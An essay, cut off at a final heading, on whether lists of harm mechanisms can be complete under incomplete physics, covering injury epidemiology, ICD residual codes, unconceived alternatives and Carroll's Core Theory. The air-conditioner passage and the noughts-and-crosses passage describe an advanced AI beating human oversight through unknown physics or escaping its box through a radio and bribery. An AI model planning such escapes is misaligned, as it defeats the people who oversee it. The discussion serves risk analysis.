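# Limits of taxonomies of harm mechanisms under unknown physics

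## What a taxonomy of harm mechanisms is, and what it means to call one exhaustive

A taxonomy of harm mechanisms classifies the ways damage can happen by the physical process that causes it. Injury researchers and safety engineers use such taxonomies, and people who study threats to humanity as a whole have tried to write one for human extinction. If somebody could show that a taxonomy was complete, every possible danger would fall under a heading that people had already considered. But physics is unfinished, and a process that no physicist has yet described might also do damage. Whether this possibility rules out every claim to completeness depends largely on what "complete" means.

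### The energy account of injury

In 1961 James J. Gibson, an experimental psychologist, proposed sorting the sources of injury by form of energy. He reasoned that only some interchange of energy can injure a living organism, and that physical energy is either mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. "The analysis can thus be exhaustive and conceptually clear," he wrote. William Haddon, a physician, quotes the passage with approval in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980). He adds that he had reached essentially the same idea on his own three months after Gibson. Haddon published his version in 1963.

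Haddon's list is longer than Gibson's. Lacerations, burns and electrocutions fit the five energies well enough. Drowning and poisoning by carbon monoxide or cyanide fit less well, since the water or poison harms the body by interfering with the energy exchange that keeps it going. Haddon attributed frostbite to a lack of the ambient heat that tissue needs, and he compared it with nutritional deficiency diseases. He recommended the term "negative agents" for such absences.

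A defender of Gibson's list could argue that it is complete because frostbite is heat leaving the tissue, which is a thermal exchange, and cyanide works by a chemical reaction. Later definitions disagree on these cases. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, set poisoning and drowning beside energy damage as "analogous categories". A study from Ghana, *Head Injury Prevalence in a Population of Injured Patients Seeking Care*, classes poison as chemical energy but treats drowning and freezing separately, as the lack of a vital element. It also classes the shock wave of an explosion as radiant energy, though most physicists would call it mechanical. These works reclassified known kinds of injury rather than identifying new ones, and a list is hard to prove wrong when its categories can be redrawn this easily.

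All these lists sort harm mechanisms, the physical processes by which causes produce damage, as distinct from who caused the damage or what was lost. Haddon insisted on a related distinction between the agent of an injury and the vehicle that carries it. An electric line is a vehicle of electricity, and a hot rivet is a vehicle of heat. He criticised the epidemiologist John Gordon, who in 1949 had named a glass-panelled door and a loose board as agents. People can cut themselves without a door and fall without a board, so neither object is necessary for the kind of injury it caused. The distinction matters for completeness because a list of dangerous objects has no end, while a list of energies is short enough that one can at least imagine finishing it.

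A complete list of harm mechanisms covers only one step in the causal chain of an accident. *Conceptual and Definitional Issues in Occupational Injury Epidemiology* (Hagberg, Christiani and colleagues, 1997) describes a maintenance worker who steps into the work zone of a welding robot that looks idle while a control is set wrongly. The mechanism is thermal energy from the torch, which may be necessary for the injury but is not sufficient. The list would not explain why the control was set wrongly.

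A primitive is a basic process that the taxonomy's other basic processes cannot combine to produce. A combination is a mechanism built from primitives already on the list, however surprising it is. If a roofer touches a live cable and the shock throws him off his ladder, electrical and then mechanical energy have injured him, so the accident doesn't require a sixth entry on Gibson's list. What counts as a primitive depends on the scale at which the list describes the world. SafetyLit, an index of injury research, names chemical, electromagnetic, kinetic, nuclear and thermal energy in its definition of injury, so electrical and radiant energy plausibly fall into one category. At the scale of molecules, heat is motion, so a strict physicist might reduce Gibson's five entries further without changing what can hurt people.

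### Three senses of "exhaustive"

Gibson argues that injury requires an energy exchange and that energy comes in five forms, so every injury falls into one of five categories. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, which makes his list *exhaustive relative to a theory*, meaning that it is complete if a stated physical theory is true and covers the conditions in question. The first premise is fairly safe, at least if a failed exchange (as in drowning) may count as an exchange, because any physical change in tissue involves some change in energy. But it is safe because it is such a weak claim, and the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Gibson does not seem to have derived his five forms from anything. A few lines earlier, he gives a different list of the energies that surround a person, which includes gravitational and mechanical, radiant, thermal, and chemical energy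 but omits electricity.

A list can also be *exhaustive by definition*, complete because a residual category (an "everything else" cell) takes whatever the named cells do not. The energy account has moved in this direction. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* names eight kinds of hazardous energy, including hydraulic, pneumatic and nuclear, and then adds "or other energy". *Developing a Fundamental Theoretical Definition for Athletic Injury* also ends its list with "other forms", and it turns the first premise from a claim about physics into a definition by saying that without a transfer of energy and resulting physical harm, an injury "by definition, cannot exist". No discovery could then refute the premise, because a harm that involved no transfer of energy would have to be called something else.

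Lastly, a list may be *exhaustive relative to a record*, meaning that every case in a given body of recorded cases fits a named cell. This is the only one of the three claims that someone could verify by going through the cases one by one. However, it covers only past events that somebody recorded. A mechanism that has never operated has no entry in the record, and one that operated unrecognised may have an entry under the wrong heading.

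All three claims also need a stated domain. Haddon suggested limiting "injury" to damage that shows within 48 hours. He and Susan Baker had pointed out that people call the damage from a toxic gas an injury when the exposure is brief and concentrated, and a disease when it is long and weak. Under the 48-hour rule, a list of injury mechanisms could omit a slow mechanism and still be complete. Haddon recognized that he had drawn the line for convenience, and allowed that one could call any damage from a necessary and specific agent an injury, however slowly the agent acted.

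### What a residual category secures

A taxonomy with two cells, "mechanical" and "not mechanical", is exhaustive. The second cell holds burns, drowning, cyanide poisoning and any non-mechanical harm that physicists discover in the future. In general, any set of named cells A₁ to Aₙ becomes exhaustive if we add a cell R for the cases that belong to none of them. This follows from logic alone, so it gives no information about injuries. The members of R have in common only that they are outside the named cells, and we can't estimate how dangerous they are from that.

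Official classifications have to work this way. The international standard cited in *Purpose and Multiple Uses of ICD* defines a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories". ICD is the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's system for coding illness and death. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* describes two kinds of residual category. An "other specified" code applies when the record gives the cause but no named category fits it, and an "unspecified" code applies when the record doesn't give the cause in enough detail. If a doctor recognised a new mechanism as new, it would belong under "other specified".

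Deaths end up in the residual codes mostly because of missing paperwork. In the previous revision of the ICD, code X59 stands for "exposure to unspecified factor". *Injury death certificates without specification of the circumstances* compared its use in 125 countries and territories between 2005 and 2014 and found that it accounted for between 0% and 42.1% of deaths from external causes, with a mean of 6.4%. Georgia had the highest share, followed by Italy (31.4%) and Norway (26.0%). A neighbouring code, Y34, for unspecified events of undetermined intent, accounted for 82.6% of deaths from external causes in Azerbaijan and none in Norway. These differences come from how countries certify deaths, because the physics of injury does not vary this much between them.

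When researchers have re-examined deaths with vague codes, they have found ordinary causes. In a rural district of South Africa, civil registration put 94 of 123 injury deaths (76%) under "other", "unspecified" or undetermined codes. *Record-linkage comparison of verbal autopsy and routine civil registration death certification* matched these deaths to verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives how the person died. Most of the deaths then received a more specific code, including 25 car occupants, 13 suicides and 10 pedestrians.

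So the size of a residual cell is weak evidence of whether a list lacks a mechanism. The cell can be small even when a mechanism is missing, because a doctor who meets something new may well code it as the familiar thing it most resembles. It can also be large when nothing is missing. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, in *Residual Categories* (2010), observes that things become residual for many reasons. Only one of them, that no named cell was right for the case, bears on completeness. Some studies do not look for missing mechanisms. *Power outages and pediatric unintentional injury hospitalizations in New York State* sorts injuries into 15 categories, the last of them "other", and leaves the unspecified injuries out of its analysis. That is reasonable for a study of power cuts, but it would be a poor way to search for an unlisted mechanism.

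### Coverage against detail

One might be able to drop the residual cell by making the named cells broad enough. Michael Dickens tried something like this for existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His essay *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020) argues that risks nobody has thought of may be among the worst. He also considers the objection that there may be no such risks, and suggests that one could support it by building a comprehensive taxonomy and showing that the known risks fill it.

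He reports in a note that he attempted the taxonomy and gave up after about a dozen categories, which included extinction through molecules that bind to the machinery of cells and make it useless, and extinction through a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce. He thought it was clear that one could find many categories at this level, but they had far too little detail to explain where a risk would come from or how likely it was. He judged that a taxonomy with enough detail for that would "probably be intractably large".

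In a comment on the essay, Stefan Schubert suggested that there may not be many truly unknown risks, meaning risks outside the categories that the philosopher Toby Ord lists in his book *The Precipice*. Some of those categories are broad, so together they may cover much of the space of possible risks. Schubert acknowledged that a broad category can still contain particular risks that nobody has considered, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

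The two positions are compatible, and the disagreement is largely over what a list is for. Widening the cells can make any list exhaustive, and at the limit a single cell, "something kills everyone", is enough. But estimating a probability or designing a countermeasure requires cells narrow enough to specify what happens, and Dickens's experience suggests that their number then grows unmanageably. His was one person's attempt, described in a footnote, and a team with a better scheme might get further. Schubert's reply that Ord's categories cover *much* of the space of possible risks also requires some idea of the size of that space, which is in dispute and which nobody knows how to measure.

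Ord supplements his broad categories with rows in his table of risks for "other" and "unforeseen" anthropogenic risks. A commenter on the essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as asking for a "catch-all category" in 2002. Such rows are also residual cells, and they raise the problem of assigning a probability to a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the named ones is true.

### Lists of causes and lists of effects

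Dickens's two sample categories also both describe what goes wrong in people without specifying the cause. A virus, a pollutant or a change in culture could each end the wish to have children. Haddon's extra entry, "interference with normal energy exchange", likewise describes something the body loses, whereas an entry like "mechanical energy" describes something that acts on the body. The official definition of injury from the CDC, the US public health agency, also covers such losses, because it includes some cases of insufficient air, water or warmth. The energy taxonomy therefore mixes five categories of causes with one category of effect.

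The difference determines whether a list can classify harm from an unknown process. Suppose a process unknown to science stopped cells from using oxygen. A list of causes would have no category for it, but a list of effects would include it under loss of oxygen, next to strangulation and carbon monoxide. Similarly, doctors in the 1890s could record an X-ray burn as a burn even though no earlier list of causes included X-rays. Haddon notes that medicine has always named afflictions by how they appear until someone finds the cause, as with infantile paralysis, scurvy and Legionnaires' disease.

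Death records show the same asymmetry on a large scale. The ICD has one set of codes for the nature of an injury and another for its external cause, and the nature of the injury is often easier to identify, according to *Public health utility of cause of death data*. X59 and Y34, two codes for unspecified external causes, make up 8.1% of injury deaths in registration data that use the tenth revision. These deaths could still be classified by injury, so the researchers sorted the injuries listed on the certificates into 37 groups and worked backwards from them to find plausible causes.

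Effects are a poor guide to prevention, though. Strangulation, drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning all deprive the body of oxygen, but they require different precautions, such as narrow gaps between crib slats, a fence around the pool and a carbon monoxide detector. A list of effects is also complete only if it covers every way a body can fail. A new cause could produce a kind of failure that physicians have not described, or one that appears so late that nobody connects it with the exposure.

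People also claim completeness for lists of countermeasures. Haddon held that ten general strategies, from preventing a hazard's creation to repairing the damage, encompass "all measures actually or theoretically available" against any environmental hazard. The claim is somewhat plausible, because the strategies follow the stages that any damaging process goes through, and a process new to physics would presumably go through them too. But one can follow the advice to "interpose a material barrier" only after learning which materials stop the hazard.

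Anyone who calls a taxonomy exhaustive therefore has to say whether it classifies effects, countermeasures or causes. A claim about effects rests mainly on biology, and a claim about countermeasures rests on the logic of stages. Gibson's claim was about causes, and such claims rest on an inventory of physical processes that physicists can add to.

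## The argument that new physics could add a mechanism no list contains

The case against any complete list of causes takes four lines.

1. People build a list of harm mechanisms from the physical principles they know, so the list covers those principles and whatever they can produce in combination.
2. The list is complete only if it covers every harm that is physically possible.
3. Known physics is incomplete.
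4. So a list could cover every harm that known physics allows and still be incomplete.

If the argument is sound, it shows that nobody has proved the list complete, but not that a further mechanism exists. Similarly, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but nobody has found a counterexample either.

### A small formal version

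Let P be the set of primitives on a list, and let C(P) be the set of all mechanisms one can build from them, including the primitives themselves. Let H be the set of all physically possible harm mechanisms. The list is complete if H ⊆ C(P), meaning that one can build every possible harm mechanism from its primitives. C(P) may also contain combinations that harm nobody.

C(P) grows quickly. Suppose a mechanism is a sequence of up to three steps, each involving one of Gibson's five energies. There are then 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 possible sequences, and with no limit on the number of steps there are infinitely many. But an infinite set can still leave things out. For example, starting with 2 and repeatedly adding 2 gives infinitely many numbers but never 3.

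If physicists discovered a process q outside C(P), the six primitives would give 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sequences. All 103 new sequences would involve q. Three would contain only q (once, twice or three times in a row), and the other 100 would combine it with familiar energies. A new primitive might therefore do most of its damage in combination with familiar ones, for instance by setting off an explosive while having no direct effect on people.

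The old list becomes incomplete only if at least one of those new sequences can hurt somebody. Physicists discovered neutrinos in the twentieth century, for example, and trillions pass through every person each second, but injury researchers have not needed to add neutrino damage to their lists. The four-line argument has no premise about whether undiscovered physics is harmful, which is one reason its conclusion has to be so modest.

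Nobody can check a list directly against H, but people can try to work out H_T, the set of harms that a physical theory T allows. A proof of completeness would then have to show both that H_T ⊆ C(P), meaning the list covers every harm the theory allows, and that H ⊆ H_T, meaning the theory omits no harmful process. Showing the first is ordinary work, and roughly what Gibson was attempting. The second is a claim about the theory, so more care with the list cannot help establish it. Evidence for completeness therefore has to include how thoroughly physicists have tested T, and under what conditions.

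### How well the premises hold up

The premise about how people build lists is true of lists of causes, but not of lists of effects or lists with an "everything else" cell, both of which could include a harm from an unknown process. The argument also assumes that complicated things behave as combinations of simple ones. If living tissue obeyed a law that did not follow from the physics of its parts, C(P) would omit that law even after physicists had finished their work. That seems unlikely, but it would be another way for a list to miss something.

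By definition, a complete list covers every physically possible harm, including whatever would happen to a person near the surface of a neutron star, but most people don't want a list that broad. A list for emergency doctors needs to cover only the processes that could affect their patients. For such a list, the argument would have to assume that physics is incomplete *within that domain*, which is a much more contestable claim than that physics is incomplete somewhere.

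Few people dispute that physics is incomplete, since physicists don't know what dark matter is. But a theory can be incomplete because it is wrong about familiar conditions or because it omits something, and people who argue about future physics often consider only the first. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superintelligence with a more refined understanding of physics "very likely won't overturn laws already known", so its inventions may end up looking familiar. This is plausible for corrections, since engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein corrected it. But new physics can also add a process without overturning any known law. When Johann Ritter discovered ultraviolet light in 1801, the laws of reflection and refraction stayed the same and applied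 to ultraviolet light too.

The word "could" is also ambiguous. A thing is possible for all anyone knows if nothing that people know excludes it, and it is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. Neither kind of possibility implies the other. For all an alchemist knew, he could turn lead into gold by mixing the right substances, but the laws of nature never permitted it. A chain reaction in uranium was physically possible in 1700, when nobody had the concepts to wonder about it.

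When people say that undiscovered physics could kill everyone, they are nearly always justified only in meaning that current knowledge doesn't rule it out. The laws of nature either permit such a mechanism or they don't, regardless of what anyone knows, so our inability to exclude it doesn't show that nature permits it.

### The air conditioner

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page from a reference site with many articles on AI alignment, gives an example of a mechanism that people would fail to recognise even with a description in front of them. Someone in the eleventh century wants to cool his house. He could understand how running cool river water over nearby surfaces would help, and he might think of it himself. But if a visitor showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining how it worked, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

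The main thing our eleventh-century householder does not know is how pressure and temperature are related. In an air conditioner, a compressor squeezes a vapour until it is hotter than the outdoor air, so it loses heat to that air and condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure pipe, where it boils at a temperature below that of the room and draws heat from the indoor air. The vapour returns to the compressor. The householder could study the drawing, and perhaps get a smith to make some of the pipes, and still not see how a closed loop of tubing with no ice in it could cool a room. He would also need to learn that electricity can drive a compressor.

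Being outsmarted is a different problem from not knowing the relevant physics. Nobody could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without being able to play at least as well. But its human opponents knew all the rules and could recognise a checkmate. In the notation above, Deep Blue's winning lines were members of C(P) that its opponents had not found, whereas the air conditioner was outside C(P) for anyone whose P was eleventh-century physics. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for when an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we would not recognise in advance as successful.

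The agent in question is an advanced AI. According to its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers the related objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. This is true, but an air conditioner obeys the laws of physics too, and it would have surprised people in the eleventh century because they had worked out only some of those laws.

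The example shows a weakness in peer review of taxonomies. Expert reviewers can catch a combination that the compilers forgot, because they will see that it works once somebody mentions it. If somebody showed them a real mechanism that depended on an unknown primitive, they would probably reject it as nonsense, which would be reasonable given the evidence available to them.

The analogy has limits. Nobody in the eleventh century had a well-tested theory of heat, so the householder's ignorance was much broader than a modern physicist's. An air conditioner also has to be designed and built, and some undiscovered processes may likewise operate only inside apparatus built for the purpose. Such a process would threaten nobody until someone built the apparatus, whereas one that operated everywhere would have had billions of years to leave traces.

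History gives us reason to think that people today are in the householder's position. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. A weaker reason is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, since it is very complicated and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. This is a good reason to expect strategies that nobody has listed, but it gives little support to a new physical primitive. As far as anyone knows, a novel way to manipulate someone works through sound, light and brain chemistry, so it is a combination of existing primitives.

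On the other side, some domains do seem to be known. Chemists have observed the rules of chemical reactions with great precision and can explain them by the behaviour of the underlying molecules. One can therefore be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold using ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons, and they involve something like a million times too little energy to remove protons from a nucleus. (A weaker argument on the same side starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations.)

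The lead example rules out even methods that nobody has conceived. A chemist can know that no recipe using ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold without checking each one. So completeness claims about unknown methods are sometimes reasonable, and the historical argument can't be right about every domain. But the chemist's claim holds only for ordinary reagents. A particle accelerator can turn lead into gold by knocking three protons out of the nucleus, and this would still give an alchemist the metal he wanted. Similarly, a taxonomy might reliably cover every harm that works by chemistry and still miss one that doesn't.

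### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made the historical argument more carefully in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). His target is scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe. He is concerned with eliminative inference, which means accepting a conclusion after ruling out all of its competitors. A mechanic who replaces the alternator because the battery and the wiring are fine reasons this way, and she will be wrong if the fault lies in a part she didn't think of. The worry is older than Stanford, who quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*).

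Stanford thinks we can answer Duhem's question from history. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, breaks his argument into a claim about the past and an induction from it. The claim is that scientists have typically failed to conceive of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence of the day supported those theories about as well as the ones they believed. The induction is that today's scientists are probably failing in the same way. An unconceived alternative is a hypothesis that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. Stanford needs only the claim that the evidence available at a given time keeps failing to decide between two theories, not the more radical claim that no possible evidence could.

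Stanford's induction goes further than the four-line argument. Someone who accepts that a list's completeness is unproved may still think it likely, but the induction would be a reason to expect that something is missing.

Stanford's induction concerns missing theories, though, and a new theory doesn't always add a new mechanism of harm. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel described light as waves in an aether, and physicists eventually replaced his account with James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism and gave up the aether. Sunlight burned skin in the same way before and after the change. But Maxwell's equations set no limit on wavelength, so they allowed for kinds of radiation that nobody had yet produced, some of which turned out to be dangerous. We therefore can't tell from the replacement of a theory alone whether a list of harms had to change. To apply the induction to taxonomies,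 one would have to count past mechanisms instead of past theories.

Chakravartty replies that it would be foolish to deny that scientists fail to conceive of later theories, "since clearly, they do". In his view, realism depends on whether one can identify in advance the parts of a theory that will survive its replacement, and he proposes detailed causal knowledge as the test. Thomson, Millikan, Rutherford and Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge, and experimenters could manipulate charged things systematically. He expects later theories to keep well-confirmed properties like charge and the mathematical relations between them.

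This may make realism too easy. Stanford complains that realists identify the surviving parts only in retrospect, and Chakravartty, himself a realist, adds that a realist who trims his beliefs far enough is never wrong. He also concedes that his account is only a sketch. If it is correct, the belief that electricity can stop hearts will survive whatever physicists come to believe about electrons, so the entries already on Gibson's list are safe. But knowing which beliefs will survive doesn't reveal how many processes they omit, so it doesn't show that the list is complete. The exception would be a system that experimenters control so finely that any extra influence would show up as an unexplained error. In that case, causal knowledge would be evidence against a missing process as well as for the known ones.

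The philosopher Votsis argues that Stanford's requirements for a genuine rival theory are too weak, because a theory can meet them even if no evidence is available at all. The same objection applies to lists of harms. Anyone can imagine an undetected force that stops hearts. If such an unsupported idea is enough to make one taxonomy doubtful, it makes every taxonomy equally doubtful, whether it has two cells or took a decade to compile. A useful doubt would have to apply more strongly to some taxonomies than to others.

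Another reply, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, concludes that scientists who have heard Stanford's argument may rationally be either more optimistic or more pessimistic about the truth of their best theories. One reason is that science might not function properly if everyone felt obliged to treat theories as mere instruments. Another is that it is unclear which parts of science the problem applies to. The second reason matters more here. Stanford's historical case concerns fundamental science, especially what he calls the "inaccessible domain of nature", which includes very small, very distant or very rare things. Much of what injures people is none of these. A stove burn, for example, is easy to observe, and physicists' past error about the aether gives us little reason to doubt the physics that explains it. Stanford's induction has more force for a process that acted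 once in ten thousand years, or so slowly that nobody connected it with the damage, because such a process would be inaccessible in his sense.

Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, uses expected unifications and avoidable inconsistencies to reduce the number of possible rival theories. This approach applies fairly directly to taxonomies of harm mechanisms, because any proposed new mechanism has to fit with everything physicists have already measured. Most mechanisms that one could quickly invent do not. Requiring consistency therefore rules out many candidates, but it can't show that none remain.

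### Whether undiscovered physics is finite

Suppose Stanford is right and some mechanisms are still unknown. One might object that only a finite amount of physics is left to discover. The number of risks from it would then be finite too, and the chance that somebody finds a way to destroy everything would not have to approach certainty over time.

The undiscovered part of physics may well be finite, but nobody knows whether it is. Even if it is, that only makes the number of *primitives* finite. A single primitive can generate infinitely many sequences if their length is unlimited, so whether the number of risks is finite depends on what one counts as a separate risk.

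The objection is right about something, which a little arithmetic brings out. Let π be the probability that nature permits some undiscovered mechanism that could kill everyone, and let h be the chance, if it does, that people trigger it in any given century. The probability of surviving this danger for N centuries is

(1 − π) + π(1 − h)ᴺ.

With invented values of 10% for π and 5% for h, the risk in the first century is 0.5%, and the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about 90%. If each century had an independent risk of 0.5%, the chance of surviving a hundred would be only about 61%, and it would keep falling towards zero as more centuries passed. The results differ because whether the mechanism exists is a single fact about the universe. If it doesn't exist, every century is safe from it, however many pass.

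But in this calculation the 1 − π keeps the long-run risk down, and finiteness has very little to do with it. Knowing how many undiscovered mechanisms there are doesn't bound the danger, because there might be exactly three, one of them lethal and easy to trigger, or infinitely many, all as harmless as neutrinos. Bounding it requires a reason to think that none of them is lethal.

A finite set of primitives can still be missing from any list we have, just as the number of children who will be born in Norway next year is finite but nobody can write down their names yet. If physicists did one day discover the last primitive, nothing about it would show that it was the last. They would still need an argument from outside the list to know that the list was complete.

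A related but weak argument is that there are probably few galaxy-scale risks because nobody has named many. It treats a failure to conceive of something as evidence that it doesn't exist, an inference Stanford warns against. The premise is also harder to defend now that *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists threats that could conceivably destroy a whole galactic civilisation. One is a fleet of self-replicating probes that travel at close to the speed of light, detect life and eliminate it.

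Probes like that would take extraordinary engineering, but they don't obviously require any new physics, which suggests a limit to how much even a finished physics could help a taxonomy. A player who knows every rule of chess can still lose to a better player, through a line of play that was in C(P) all along. Knowing all the primitives means knowing all the dangers only when the game is small enough to search. Noughts and crosses is small enough, since its nine squares can be filled in only 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategies can't lose even to a perfect opponent.

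Arbital adds that the person in this last example is safe only if the opposing machine can't use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch him in the face. If that happened, a list of every possible game of noughts and crosses would still be complete, because the punch is not a move in the game.

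## What tested physics rules out, and what it leaves open

The case for a complete list of causes depends partly on how thoroughly physicists have tested the theory behind it. The physicist Sean Carroll makes the strongest argument that they have tested it enough, at least for ordinary conditions. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life.

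He expects physicists to discover more particles and forces, but he claims that none of them will matter to chemistry, biology or anything else a typical person encounters. If he is right, every harm that occurs under everyday conditions comes from particles and forces that physicists already know, and nobody will find a new primitive under those conditions.

The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. According to this theory, everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable atomic nuclei. Apart from nuclear reactions, these interact only through electromagnetism and gravity.

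### Carroll's six steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. The laws underlying everyday life, whatever they are, take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this form, and it agrees with all the experimental data from everyday conditions.
3. One could modify it in only two ways, by changing how the known fields behave or by adding new fields.
4. A change to the known fields that was large enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of such theories, and experiments limit such changes too.
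5. Experiments also show that any new field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So we have good reason to believe that we know the laws completely.

This is an eliminative inference, the kind of reasoning that Stanford distrusts. But the mechanic who wrongly replaced the alternator considered only the faults she could think of, whereas the alternatives in step 3 come from a mathematical framework. "Adding new fields" covers every new particle and force that fits the framework, including those nobody has imagined. The risk of an unconceived alternative therefore lies mostly in step 1, because the alternatives left out are those outside quantum field theory.

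### Effective field theory and the cutoff

In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of fields that fill all of space. To predict how two particles will scatter, physicists add up contributions from "virtual" particles, which appear only in the middle of the process. The sum includes virtual particles of every energy, even energies that no experiment has reached, so calculating it seems to require knowing about particles that nobody has discovered.

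*Gravitons and pions* (Donoghue 2019) explains how physicists get around this. Because of the uncertainty principle, the effects of very heavy particles don't travel far at low energies. They look like interactions at a single point, and physicists can represent them with measured constants. Similarly, a plumber can measure how easily water flows without knowing that it is made of molecules. A theory built this way is called an effective field theory. It states the range of energies within which it should hold, and the top of that range is called the cutoff.

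Carroll puts the cutoff for the Core Theory at 10¹¹ electron volts per particle. (An electron volt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt.) The Large Hadron Collider collides protons at a total of 10¹³ electron volts, but each proton's energy is spread among many constituents, so 10¹¹ is a reasonable figure for collisions between individual particles. Everyday energies are far lower. A bond between two carbon atoms holds 3.6 electron volts, a proton in a speeding bullet has a kinetic energy of about 0.01 electron volts, and the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases about 18 million electron volts. Carroll sets the everyday ceiling at 10⁹ electron volts, a hundredth of the cutoff, to leave a margin.

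The gap matters because the leftover effects of unknown heavy physics shrink as the energy falls further below the cutoff. The theory contains infinitely many small correction terms, each suppressed by some power of the energy divided by the cutoff. A term that falls as the square of this ratio is suppressed to one part in 10,000 at the everyday ceiling, and to one part in 10²⁰ at 10 electron volts, a typical energy for chemistry.

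Newton's law of gravity has no such built-in limit. Before Einstein, nobody could tell from the law whether it would fail for strong gravity, for weak gravity, at high speeds or for some special kind of matter. Physicists had to find out from observations, such as those of Mercury's orbit. But if they have tested an effective field theory up to some energy, they have a reason to trust it in untested situations below that energy, such as inside a liver.

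Physicists can make predictions about gravity without a final theory of it. Donoghue gives the quantum correction to Newton's attraction, which no discovery at high energies would change. For two small masses a metre apart, the correction is about three parts in 10⁷⁰.

Step 4 needs two qualifications. First, the estimates above assume that the constants in front of the correction terms are roughly ordinary in size, an assumption physicists call naturalness. Donoghue points out that an effective field theory doesn't need it, since the constants take whatever values experimenters measure. Very large constants would mean that the theory broke down at a lower energy than expected, so the step depends on experimental limits as well as the theoretical expectation. Second, the cutoff limits the effects of heavy unknowns only. A light, weakly interacting particle could exist at everyday energies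 unnoticed, and only experiments can limit that possibility.

### Unknown particles

An undiscovered particle that can damage tissue must interact with electrons or nuclei. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, relates that interaction to one that physicists can look for in a collider.

Anything that acts on ordinary matter can also come out of a collision between particles of ordinary matter, provided the collision has enough energy. This follows from crossing symmetry, which relates the probabilities of two processes. In the first, an electron and a particle X approach each other, exchange something and move apart. In the second, an electron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle) annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. Rotating a diagram of the first process by ninety degrees, and treating any particle that now travels backwards in time as its antiparticle, gives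 a diagram of the second.

Physicists at the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran from 1989 to 2000, looked for such particles indirectly. They produced large numbers of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once. Every additional way to decay shortens the Z's life and widens the spread of energies at which it appears. Physicists usually report the result as a number of light neutrino types, though any unseen particle among the decay products would raise the number. Carroll quotes a figure of 2.9840 ± 0.0082, close to the three known types. He concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter. Carroll estimates that, of all the neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one will interact with an atom in that person's body.

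Physicists have since revised the measured number of neutrino types. The old value was about two standard deviations below three, whereas an extra particle would have raised it. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) traced part of the shortfall to the dense bunches of particles in the beams, which had biased the count of collisions. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, then recalculated the rate of the reference process that the experiments had used for this count. The revised number is 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which is consistent with three.

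A fourth ordinary neutrino would add one to the count, which is about 135 times the new uncertainty. But a particle that coupled to the Z a tenth as strongly as a neutrino would add only about 0.01, and the measurement could easily miss it. The revision leaves slightly more room for such a particle, because two standard deviations above the central value is now 3.011 instead of 3.000. There is little reason to worry about harm from it, since it should affect people even less than neutrinos do. A bigger caveat is that LEP measured what Z bosons decay into, so extending the result to particles that interact in other ways takes further argument. For heavier particles, Carroll relies on other collider searches.

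A stable particle much heavier than 10¹¹ electron volts could be out of reach of present colliders. It can't be common, though, because astronomers would have noticed if such particles outweighed dark matter. For a particle of mass *m* in electron volts, the limit in the solar system is about

(3 × 10¹¹ / *m*) particles per litre.

At a mass of 10¹¹, this allows three particles per litre, while a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Carroll finds it hard to imagine that anything so dilute could matter in everyday life.

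Dark matter in our part of the galaxy should be moving at about 200 kilometres a second. At that speed, three particles per litre means about 60,000 cross each square centimetre every second. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make a heavy particle harmless, and showing that it is harmless also requires evidence that it rarely interacts with tissue. But people have presumably always been exposed to these particles, so any harm from them would already be part of the background of illness rather than a new danger.

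### Unknown forces

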